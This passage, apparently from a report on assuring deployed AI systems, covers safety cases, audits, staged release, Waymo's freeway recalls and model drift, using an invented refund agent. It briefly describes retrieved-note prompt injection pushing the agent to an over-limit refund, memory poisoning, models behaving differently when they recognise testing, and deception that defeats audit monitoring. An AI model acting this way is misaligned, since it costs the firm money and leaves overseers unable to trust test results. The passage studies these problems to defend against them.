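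The argument for the first claim is statistical. This result puts the failure rate between about 0.3% and 0.9%. If a second reviewer finds that the answer key listed five wrong payments as correct, the number of failures rises to 15 and the range becomes about 0.4% to 1.2%, which no longer supports the claim. The agent may still be good enough, but the firm has to test more requests, improve the agent or make a weaker claim.

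Writing out the argument can also expose a missing claim. If hostile customers drew $20,000 a day in undeserved refunds, five days of losses would cancel the $100,000 a year that the agent earns at a failure rate of 0.5%. The daily limit is therefore not enough by itself. The firm must also claim that its staff would notice an attack within a day or two, and support that claim with evidence such as an unannounced drill.

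Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants. Engineers traditionally divide a plant into parts whose behaviour they understand, then argue that the whole is safe because the parts are. Developers of large models discover many capabilities only after training, so a list of hazards may have gaps that nobody can see from the design. For tasks with no agreed right answer, the developer can argue only that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, and that argument is weak if nobody has measured the old error rate. The refund firm could avoid this problem by having its clerks settle the same 2,000 requests.

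A firm that wants to release a system has little incentive to look for defeaters, so Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or an accredited third party check the developer's case. At the refund firm, someone from the finance department could review the case, provided their bonus does not depend on the launch.

### R-BED's rules for severe harms

A safety case can still leave open what the firm should do when some claims have good evidence and others do not. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, published in November, proposes rules for that decision. R-BED stands for Risk-Based Evaluability Design. It separates failures from harms, because a control may stop a failure before it hurts anyone:

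expected loss per request = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity

If the refund agent fails on 0.5% of requests and the payment system stops 40% of those failures, the expected loss is 0.5% × 60% × $200, or $0.60 per request instead of $1. This formula covers only harm from failures. Srivastava separately treats misuse and harm from a system that works as intended, such as an agent that correctly applies an unfair policy.

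R-BED credits a control only with the effect that tests have demonstrated. In one invented example, failures lead to harm in 12 of 40 tests without a control and in 1 of 80 with it. The control seems to prevent 96% of the harm, but a cautious estimate that allows for the small samples is only 59%. Firms also cannot assume that controls fail independently. If one control fails 10% of the time and another 20%, both will fail 2% of the time if their failures are independent, but as much as 10% of the time if they share a cause.

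Reviewers mark each claim as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. The firm then deploys the system, restricts it, escalates the decision to a higher authority, repairs the system or stops it. Eight rules govern deployment and restricted use. Some apply to every system. For example, a named person must authorise the release, and the firm must fix the acceptable failure rate before the test. Stricter rules apply if a possible harm is severe or irreversible:

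- The firm cannot fully deploy the system while any claim connected with that harm is unresolved.
- It can run a restricted version only if a proven control outside the model blocks the route to the harm. Serving fewer customers is not enough.
- Some evidence must come from outside the team that built the system, and neither the evaluator nor the business owner can approve the release.

Adding a safeguard does not move a harm into a lower class. Otherwise, a firm could use an untested control to avoid the rules that would require testing it.

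Srivastava demonstrates the rules on a refund agent, again with invented results. In three of 20 tests, instructions hidden in a retrieved note make the agent attempt a refund above its limit. The payment system blocks all 25 forced attempts at such refunds, but with so few attempts, the true rate at which they get through could be as high as 13.7%. The firm had set a maximum of 10% for a small pilot, so the claim that the system blocks such refunds is unresolved. The firm then adds a separate authorisation check, and an independent team sees no refund get through in 60 attempts, which lowers the upper bound to 6%.

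The claim now has enough support for a pilot but not for full deployment, because the firm allows no unauthorised refunds and has no evidence from realistic use that the agent complies. The firm can run the agent on 5% of support tickets for 30 days, with the tested controls in place. If it had checked only whether the agent's final replies were correct, it might have missed the problem, since the agent can write a sensible reply after attempting a forbidden payment.

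The absolute ban is hard to apply because no number of clean trials can show that something never happens. Someone has to decide how many are enough, which turns the ban into a very low permitted rate. The rules also don't account for the losses from false holds. Limiting a good refund agent to 5% of requests for a year would forgo 95% of what it could have earned that year.

Srivastava lists seven hypotheses about the benefits of R-BED but has not yet tested any of them. One is that the rules would block releases that experts consider unsupported without blocking many that they consider justified. Another is that teams could keep the required records at an acceptable cost. Srivastava also warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

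### Audits of frontier developers

The possible harms from the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, include large cyberattacks and help with building weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead. A developer may control its public chatbot well while its own staff use a riskier model with fewer restrictions. It may also protect its public service but leave the model's weights exposed, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards.

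The proposal has four levels of assurance.

| Level | Duration and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, test records, interviews | Careless testing; selective reporting of good results | Faults in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
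| 3. High | Several years; all models, training data and major decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The column on what auditors could miss is especially useful to anyone who relies on an audit. At Level 2, for instance, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's tests. If a developer misreported five of its 100 tests and the auditors repeated ten at random, they would have a 42% chance of picking at least one of the five.

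Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for all frontier developers now and Level 2 for the leading ones soon. They loosely estimate that audits would cost from a few hundred thousand dollars at Level 1 to several million a year at the highest level. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026, so the findings listed for them are predictions. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits.

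Few assessments had reached even Level 1 by December 2025, when most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first Level 1 audits.

Published reports are a poor substitute for confidential access. They rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and a reader cannot tell whether anyone softened or withheld unfavourable results.

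A favourable finding can also rest on narrow grounds. For example, after a three-week Level 1 audit, an auditor might report no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. In a safety case, this would support an inability argument, which is the claim that a system is safe because it lacks the dangerous capability. That argument would fail for a more capable model, so the finding is weak evidence about the system's successors, even if the developer keeps every safeguard.

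Outside assessments were still voluntary for developers in December 2025, and only a few took part. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the frontier systems they buy, with stricter requirements for uses where failures could do more harm, such as health and defence. These requirements would bind only developers that want government contracts.

### Certifying the process or the product

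An assessor can examine how an organisation works, what a particular system does, or both. Saparning (2026) argues in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that a firm with a certified management system can still deploy a biased or unsafe product, while a hospital needs to know whether it may use a specific system for a specific purpose. Saparning presents no data, but the reasoning is sound.

A product certificate answers the hospital's question more directly, but it can rest only on failures that testers can provoke or count. Process evidence is most valuable for failures too rare to appear in a test. Process evidence can also be cheaper for a firm with many products, because one assessment of how the firm investigates faults applies to all of them.

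For conventional software, traceability links evidence about the development process fairly directly to the finished product. That link is looser for a trained model, since two teams can follow the same documented procedure and produce models that behave differently. Process certification alone therefore deserves less weight for an AI model than for a flight computer. A buyer could reasonably use certification to choose a supplier, then rely on a trial of the actual system to decide whether to release it.

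### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The company under assessment often chooses and pays its assessor. Under the AI Act, a provider that needs a notified body can usually choose any of them, and Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this reliance on private assessors hired by providers. An assessor that rejects a client may immediately lose that client's future fees, while the harm from approving a bad system falls mostly on other people and may take years to appear. Accreditation bodies supervise assessors and can counteract this pressure if they check the quality of the assessments as well as the paperwork.

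Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also suggest a separate body that would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. From Level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. A regulator could also measure leniency directly by giving several assessors the same system with known faults and counting how many each one finds.

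Removing the fee would not make auditors fully independent. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators of frontier models also depend on developers' goodwill for access. An auditor that charges nothing may still soften its conclusions if the developer can deny it future access. A legal right of access, enforced by a regulator, would address this better than changing who pays.

### Whether certified products fail less

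Comparing the failure rates of certified and uncertified products is not enough to show whether certification works. Suppose half of all suppliers are careful and their products fail 0.5% of the time, while the rest are careless and their products fail 1% of the time. If 80% of the careful suppliers and 20% of the careless ones seek a certificate, certified products will fail 0.6% of the time and uncertified ones 0.9%. Certification would look effective even if it had changed nothing. A buyer could still use the certificate to find careful suppliers, but making it compulsory would not make products safer.

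The bias can also make certification look less effective than it is. Regulators require certification mainly for dangerous products, so certified products may cause more harm on average than uncertified ones even if certification makes each of them safer.

Aviation's safety record cannot show whether certification reduces failures. All commercial aircraft software goes through approval, so there is no similar uncertified group to compare it with, and pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation also make flying safer. The AI Act has no record yet because its requirements for high-risk systems have not taken effect.

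The postponement gives researchers time to prepare a better comparison. They could measure the failure rates of hiring systems before December 2027, then compare how those rates change afterward in systems that must comply and in older systems that remain exempt. The two groups would still differ, since providers might rush their weakest products to market before the deadline, but the earlier measurements would show by how much. Providers would need to report both failures and exposure, using the same definition of failure throughout.

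## Limited release and monitoring as part of the test

Neither a trial before release nor a certificate can fully show how customers will treat an AI system that can pay out real money. That evidence has to come from real use, but a firm can choose how much real use to risk at a time. Many software companies therefore release a system in stages and make sure they can return to the old process.

| Stage | What the refund firm does | What it can learn | What stays hidden |
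|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The agent decides live requests, but only the clerks' decisions take effect | How often the agent and the clerks disagree on today's requests | How customers and payment tools would respond to the agent |
| Small share | The agent settles a random 5% of requests | The failure rate in real use | Failures much rarer than one in 400, and problems at full volume |
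| Stepwise expansion | The share rises to 20%, 50% and 100% | Rarer failures, and faults that appear only at high volume | Failures that take longer than one step to come to light |
| Rollback | All requests go back to the clerks | Whether the firm can still work without the agent | Failures the agent would have made later |

Shadow running is cheap because the clerks have to settle the requests anyway, and their decisions serve as a provisional answer key. In one week, the agent could decide all 2,000 requests for about $880 in computing. If it disagreed with the clerks on 3% of them, a reviewer would need about five hours, at a cost of $200, to find out who was right. Computing and review together would cost about 54 cents a request. The firm should also review some of the cases where the agent and the clerks agreed, since both may be wrong.

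A shadow agent doesn't issue payments, so shadow testing can't reveal whether it would pay twice after a timeout. It also can't test the agent in a real conversation, because the customer's second message responds to what the clerk wrote. Customers who might try to trick a machine have no reason to do so while a clerk is still answering them.

Once the agent acts, its decisions change what happens next, which makes some failures hard to recognise. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* gives the example of a safety monitor that makes a self-driving car brake. If no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary, and analysts have to work out what would have happened without it from data the car logged beforehand. The refund firm has a similar problem when the agent refuses a valid claim and the customer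 gives up. To find these failures, clerks would have to reassess a sample of the refused claims.

Rollback limits future losses but does not recover money that the agent has already paid out. *The Rollback Is the Product*, a practitioner's blog post (paddo, 2026), reports that configuration, data and automation triggered the worst outages of the past year, so the firm should be able to restore the old prompt, policy documents and settings as well as the old model. Rollback also requires people to take over the agent's work. At five minutes a request, taking back 5% of the work requires about eight hours a week, and taking back all of it requires about 167 hours, or four full-time clerks.

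### A pilot or a bench test

A four-week pilot on 5% of traffic gives the refund firm 400 live cases. The table compares this pilot with a full release and with 400 bench tests, which run on an isolated copy of the system, at the cautious price of $50 per test.

| Source of evidence | Cases | Failures if the agent is bad (2%) | Cost if the agent is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release for four weeks | 8,000 | 160 | $32,000 |
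| 5% of traffic for four weeks | 400 | 8 | $1,600 |
| Bench tests | 400 | 8, all harmless | $20,000 |

These figures don't include the $2 the agent saves on each live request. The bench tests cost $20,000 even if the agent is good, while a good agent would probably have no failures in the pilot.

To find out when the bench becomes cheaper, the firm needs the average failure rate it expects before testing. With a 0.8 probability that the agent is good and a 0.2 probability that it is bad, this is

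0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%

A live case therefore costs 0.48% of the severity on average, and a bench case costs $50. The two are equal when

severity = $50 / 0.0048 ≈ $10,400

If a failure costs $200, a live case costs the firm about 96 cents on average, compared with $50 for a bench case, so the pilot is a much cheaper source of evidence. Paying a clerk $3.33 to check each live case lowers the threshold, the failure cost above which bench cases are cheaper, only to about $9,700. Without the clerk's check, the threshold falls to about $2,100 if bench cases cost $10 each.

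The threshold also depends on what the firm has already learned. An agent that has passed the 200-case bench test with no more than one failure is probably good, and its expected failure rate is about 0.14%. More bench testing is then cheaper than testing in production only if a failure costs more than about $35,000. This is a reason to do some bench testing first and then continue in production.

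The pilot's results would be nearly as useful as knowing for certain whether the agent is good. If the firm expands the agent only if it fails at most twice in 400 cases, it will hold back a good agent 0.8% of the time and expand a bad one 1.3% of the time. This rule adds about $38,000 to the expected result, compared with $40,000 for certain knowledge.

The pilot's main cost is delay. If the agent will become obsolete on a fixed date, the pilot forgoes about $10,000 in expected earnings by leaving 95% of requests with the clerks for four weeks. Running the agent on 20% of traffic for one week would also give 400 cases and forgo only about $2,200, but a week is less likely to include unusual conditions. If the order system is overloaded on one day in 20, independently from day to day, a four-week pilot has a 76% chance of including such a day, compared with 30% for a one-week pilot.

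### When the pilot is the wrong choice

Three conditions can overturn this calculation:

- **Irreversible harm.** The threshold treats every loss as money that the firm can pay. It doesn't apply to a death, or to a customer's address reaching someone who intends to hurt them. The firm should look for such failures on the bench and block them with controls outside the model before any live use.
- **Failures that people notice late.** If only a quarter of failures come to light during the pilot, a bad agent will show about two failures instead of eight. It then has a 68% chance of meeting the pass mark, compared with 1.3% if the firm sees every failure. Customers rarely report overpayments, so the firm cannot rely on complaints.
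- **Harm to outsiders.** The severity has to include losses that the firm does not pay. A leak that costs each of 200 customers $100 does $20,000 of damage, which is above the threshold even if the firm's own loss is nothing.

A pilot is also a poor way to learn about attacks. The firm learns about its defences only if hostile customers find the agent during those four weeks, and it then bears the losses from any attack that succeeds. The 20 hostile bench cases in the earlier example would cost $1,000 and harm nobody.

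### How safe operation builds confidence

The refund agent can have a few ordinary failures and still be worth keeping. For failures that the firm cannot accept even once, such as a payment above the agent's limit, it needs to know how likely one is after a clean record. Littlewood and Strigini's result for failure-free hours also applies to requests. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, the next *m* uses after *n* clean ones will also be clean with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance that another *n* uses will be clean is therefore about 50%. After 400 clean cases, the firm could allow only 21 more for a 95% chance of no failure.

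Firms usually know more than this prior reflects, but a small doubt can still account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which an assessor is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap is one in 10 million per mission, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The overall risk is about one in 1,000 per mission, almost all of it from the doubt. If the system completes 500 missions safely, the doubt nearly disappears and the risk falls to about one in 135,000. But the firm has to accept a roughly 10% chance of a mishap during those 500 missions.

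Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turn this idea into a rule for expanding a release. The assessor states only a probability *P* that the system has no dangerous faults and will therefore never cause a mishap. If it does have one, its failure rate *q* is unknown. After *n* safe uses, the chance that the next *m* are safe is at least the lowest value, over all possible *q*, of

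[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n + m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

The worst *q* is low enough that a faulty system could easily have survived so far, but high enough that the system may well fail soon. The result depends almost entirely on *P* and the ratio of future use to past use. The table gives the prior confidence the assessor needs.

| Future use as a multiple of past use | For a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
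|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor who is 82% confident beforehand can double the exposure with a 95% chance of no mishap, whereas the uniform prior gives 50%. For 100 times the past use, the assessor needs to be almost as confident beforehand as afterwards, so the safe record adds very little.

The refund agent will certainly make mistakes, so the firm cannot apply this rule to the agent as a whole. It could apply it to the payment system's limit, which is simple enough to have no faults. If the firm is 92% confident that the limit is faultless and sees no breach in 400 requests, it can allow 2,000 more, which is five weeks at 20% of traffic or one week at full volume. If there is still no breach, it can allow another 12,000. Because a faultless limit never fails, the chance that a breach ever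 occurs cannot exceed 8%, the firm's original doubt.

The permitted exposure is a number of uses, so it runs out faster as a release grows. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company operates five vehicles safely for two years. With the same 92% prior confidence, this record permits another 600 vehicle-months of operation, enough for ten years with five vehicles. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts about ten months, though it grows again as the larger fleet operates safely. Adding three vehicles a month for the first year keeps the margin above 15 months.

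The method works only while the system has no mishaps, because a single one proves that the system has a dangerous fault and removes all the confidence gained from earlier use. Past uses must also resemble future ones, so a safe summer is poor evidence of safety in winter. The system must stay the same, unless the company can show that each change leaves it at least as safe. Bishop and colleagues consider the method suitable for vehicles in controlled places such as mines, but only for the early period of cars on public roads, because even an acceptably safe model will eventually have accidents there.

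### What the records have to contain

Operating data that lacks detail can lead assessors to claim too much. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* examines a monitor that can fail either by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none. If the log records that the monitor failed but not how, an assessor may conclude that relatively few further successes are enough to restore confidence in it.

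Knowing the type of failure can make an assessor's conclusion about the system much less favorable. If a good monitor might almost never miss a danger, one miss is strong evidence that this monitor is bad. In one calculation, regaining 95% confidence after a failure took about 1,000 times as many successes when the assessor knew its type and could set a minimum failure rate for each type. If the assessor could set a minimum only for the total failure rate, no number of successes was enough. Before the first failure, not knowing the type made no difference.

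These results come from an extremely cautious method and invented reliability targets, so the factor of 1,000 doesn't apply directly to refunds, but the practical lesson does. The refund firm should record whether each failure was a wrong payment, a wrong refusal or a leak, along with the agent's version, the customer's request and the state of the tools. Without the version, it might count successes from an agent it has since replaced.

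### Waymo's staged release

Waymo's driverless taxis are a large example of staged release. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over more than 270 million miles to June 2026, a reduction of 82%. Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, a reduction of 95%. This implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers, so the 95% figure is based on very few events.

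An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, found a similar but smaller advantage. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Of the four cities, only Austin had a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

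Waymo had also expanded to freeways in stages. It offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo's overall safety record is weak evidence about its newer freeway driving. An earlier version of its safety page compared its cars only with human drivers on surface streets, which exclude freeways.

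The freeway failures recurred over several months:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 cars after several drive past ramp closures into construction sites |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| Mid-November | Waymo stops freeway rides in every market |
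| 19 November | Waymo files a recall over closed freeway lanes, with no final fix yet |

Miller (2026) reports the June recall in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, and Rivers (2026) gives the incident counts in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, but California's regulator called its freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the ban was the second halt to freeway rides in the state that year.

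Releasing in stages limited the disruption, because Waymo could withdraw from freeways and keep serving city streets. It also returned to an earlier stage of freeway work instead of abandoning it. Tests with trained specialists on board were to continue, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). But Waymo halted freeway rides nationwide only after the regulator acted. A rule set in advance to stop after the third closed-lane incident would have prevented up to eight of the 11. Whether three was the right threshold would depend on how many miles the cars drove on freeways.

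Monitoring also has to continue after a repair, because the repair may not work. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are examining whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

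### Releasing changes on automated checks alone

Some companies let software decide whether a change can go live. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed businesses about this in July and August 2026. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports the answers from organisations that use autonomous agents:

| Policy on production changes | July | August |
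|---|---|---|
| Allow some on automated checks alone, or plan to within a year | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval | 20% | 42% |

Only 32% of respondents in August already allowed such changes. The fall may not reflect a change among businesses generally, because the two surveys questioned different, self-selected groups and the August group had 140 respondents. But the mix of respondents does not fully explain the fall, since the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell among people with the final say over AI purchases, from 88% to 61%.

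In the past year, 61% of organisations that test before deployment had at least one agent or feature pass internal tests and then cause a failure that affected customers. This doesn't show that the tests were poor. If each approved release had a 5% chance of such a failure, a company with 20 releases a year would have a 64% chance of at least one.

Human approval does not guarantee that a change will work in production either. Paddo cites a New Relic survey of 200 engineering leaders. At review, 94% rated AI-written code better than human code, but 78% reported more production incidents that they traced to AI-written code. Paddo notes that the survey did not link particular reviewed changes to later failures. A sensible rule for the refund firm would be to let automated checks approve a change for 5% of traffic, then require live results and a person's approval before expanding it.

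### Release earlier and keep testing

Research on ordinary software gives some support to releasing before testing is complete. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) summarises a 2012 model by Jiang and colleagues in which a company continues testing after release. The company may release earlier, with more faults in the program, yet have fewer failures in use over the program's lifetime, because its testers find faults that users would otherwise encounter.

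In a 2006 model by Arora and colleagues, a company with many customers may do best to sell first and fix later, because repairing a fault has a fixed cost and sending the repair to another customer costs little. Even so, a monopolist in the model releases later and with fewer faults than would be best for society. This is a counterexample to the assumption that companies always release too early, though the model covers only ordinary software and a single seller.

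Gal-Or and colleagues study bug bounties, which are payments to outside researchers who report security flaws privately. In their model, a bounty makes an honest researcher more likely to find a severe flaw before a criminal does, so the company gains less from further delay and releases earlier. They warn that this holds in practice only if the company can check the reports and deploy repairs safely, and they recommend bounties in addition to internal testing. The refund firm could pay people to report wording that fools its agent, but it would waste the money if it could not correct the weakness.

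Repairs to an AI model are less dependable than repairs to ordinary software. Continued testing therefore justifies an earlier release only if the company can also restrict or withdraw the system when a repair doesn't work.

The main objection is that early release turns users into test subjects. If the refund agent is bad, about eight customers in the pilot will experience a failure. But the first users of any system face failures that testing missed, and a small release exposes fewer people to them. The risk to these customers should be compared with the risk they would face from the clerks. Their average failure rate in the pilot is 0.48%, which leaves them no worse off on average if the clerks mishandle 0.5% of requests, but is almost five times the risk if the clerks mishandle only 0.1%.

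The firm can tell customers that they are dealing with an agent, let them choose a clerk instead, and repay their full losses. If the agent is bad, this would add only about $800 to the cost of the pilot, at $100 for each customer's lost time and bank charges. Customers who stay with the agent may have simpler requests, which would make it look better than it is. The firm can correct for this by comparing the requests of the two groups.

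Pedestrians and road workers cannot opt out of sharing a road with a driverless car, so a public authority has to decide on their behalf what risk is acceptable. The authority needs prompt reports of incidents and of the miles driven in each setting, and the power to stop the release before anyone is hurt.

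## How change undermines a past qualification

The refund firm's March trial is evidence about performance in November only if the firm is still running the agent it tested, customers still send the same mix of requests, and one result still doesn't affect the next. Different changes violate different conditions.

| What changes | Example | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier replaces it with a newer version | Same system |
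| The scaffold or tools | A developer adds a sentence to the prompt | Same system |
| Stored memory or retrieved documents | The agent saves a mistaken note and reuses it | Same system, independent trials |
| Inputs and users | More customers return part of an order | Same input distribution |
| The system, through its own use | The agent retrains on last month's refunds | All three |

The table should also include changes in human behaviour. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, lists them among the changes that can make a safety claim lapse. For example, a clerk who reads every large payment request in March may be approving them without reading them by November.

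### Changes to the model

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. This is the best-known measurement of a model update, though it is now mainly of historical interest.

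Much of GPT-4's drop in accuracy came from a change in how it responded to the prompt. In March, an instruction to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, it did not follow the instruction, gave answers of about four characters and classified almost every number as composite. It scored about 50% because half of the numbers were prime. On a test containing only composite numbers, the June version would have scored almost perfectly, and the update would have looked like an improvement.

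Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that these were openly different versions. The 2023 study therefore shows that an update can undo a qualification, but not that suppliers change models without notice. Some of the difference was noise. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the study found that a single version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

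Later work confirms that a newer model is not reliably better. *The Moving Target* (2026) made 40 comparisons on trustworthiness benchmarks between one generation of an open chat model and the next. Scores changed by 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 points expected from chance, and fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons.

Evidence of unannounced changes is harder to get. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (the addresses at which programs call a model) and recorded the probabilities of the first word fragment in each reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which many companies host, and none affected the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a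 44% chance of at least one change between March and November.

No provider confirmed a particular change, though one said it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of the 37 changes may have had no effect on the quality of answers.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 run through the same API in August and October. Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but the ratio had roughly reversed by October. Results for the older ChatGPT-4o were about the same in both months, so a difference in test procedure is a less likely explanation for the change.

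In the other case, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o, which is supposed to stay fixed. A measure of the model's influence on an agent averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked their procedure and concluded that only an unannounced update could explain the change. But a fault in the test software could also produce a zero every time, so this case is weak evidence that date-stamped versions change.

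A firm can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version of a model instead of using its general name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten successive releases in 19 months. None of the nine providers it examined gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the provider's published safety evaluation. A qualification earned on one host may also not hold on another. For example, Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service lacks.

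It is technically possible to verify that a deployed system is the same one that was tested. The hosting company Replicate, for example, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from its contents. A tester who records the hash can later confirm that nothing in the deployment has changed.

### Changes around the model

A system can get worse while its model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks about falling quality. Willison (2026) reports that the cause was three changes to the scaffold, not the models. The table combines his account with reports from Anthropic, InfoQ (2026) and The Decoder (*Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*).

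| Change | Dates in 2026 | Why tests didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to make replies faster | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed only slightly worse results on most tasks |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | The tests were too narrow to detect a 3% fall in quality |

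Anthropic's staff also used different builds of the product than its customers did, so their daily use only partly tested the version customers had. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, which made the complaints look like ordinary variation.

A drop of three percentage points is hard to detect even with a good test. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes about 215 runs of each version, and by the same formula, detecting a drop from 90% to 87% takes about 1,900. A developer who edits the prompt every week is unlikely to run that many each time.

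The bug that deleted earlier reasoning was a failure of memory, which can also break the assumption that trials are independent. Pan and colleagues use "zombie memory" to mean stale stored information that an agent keeps reusing. They also cite research in which attackers planted false memories in an agent just by sending it queries.

Suppose that on one request in 1,000, the refund agent saves a wrong note, such as "discount codes don't reduce refunds", which later causes it to overpay other customers. At 2,000 requests a week, it has an 86% chance of saving at least one such note in its first week. A trial that clears the memory before each case would never reveal these overpayments. To detect them, the firm would have to run long sequences of requests without clearing the memory, and count each sequence as one trial.

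An agent's behavior can also change when the documents it retrieves change. If someone uploads a draft policy to the folder the agent searches, the agent may apply it the same day, even though the model, prompt and code are unchanged. A version number that covers only the software will stay the same.

### New requests and systems that learn

When only the requests change, the firm can sometimes limit the damage on paper. If no kind of request becomes more than *w* times as common as it was in the test, then

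new failure rate ≤ *w* × old failure rate

In the earlier example, partial refunds grew from 10% to 30% of requests, so *w* is 3. The old rate was about 0.6%, so the new one could not exceed about 1.7%, and it was about 1.3%. The rule gives no limit when a kind of request was missing from the test, because its share has grown from zero and *w* is infinite.

The agent itself may cause the shift. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites the argument that an effective model should change the world it operates in, so a shift in its inputs can be a sign of success. If the refund agent pays within a minute, more customers may find small claims worth making. The firm cannot avoid this shift by drawing a better sample from its old records.

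Some models also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested, so a pass may not carry over to real use even if nobody has updated anything.

A system that learns from its own use can break all three assumptions at once. Each update changes the system, its training data depends on its earlier decisions, and those decisions can influence what customers send next. Pan and colleagues add that such a system can alter the process that generates its later improvements. A test of the March version is therefore only indirect evidence about the system after six months of learning.

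### How far an update spreads

Developers usually describe an update by its purpose, such as better answers to medical questions. If the update changed only those answers, a firm could retest them and keep its old evidence for everything else. Regulators in the EU and the US already accept some changes that a developer has declared in advance. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) tested whether updates change only what their developers say they will.

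Before training, the developer declares a region of inputs where the update is meant to change the model's decisions, and publishes a hash of the description so that nobody can change the region later. The tester then gives the original and updated models the same inputs and compares their decisions.

leakage = share of decisions outside the region that change

containment = share of all changed decisions that are inside the region

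Neither measure requires the tester to know the correct answers, because the tester only compares one version with the other. Beneficial changes outside the region also count as leakage, so the result shows where the update changed the system's behavior but not whether it was an improvement.

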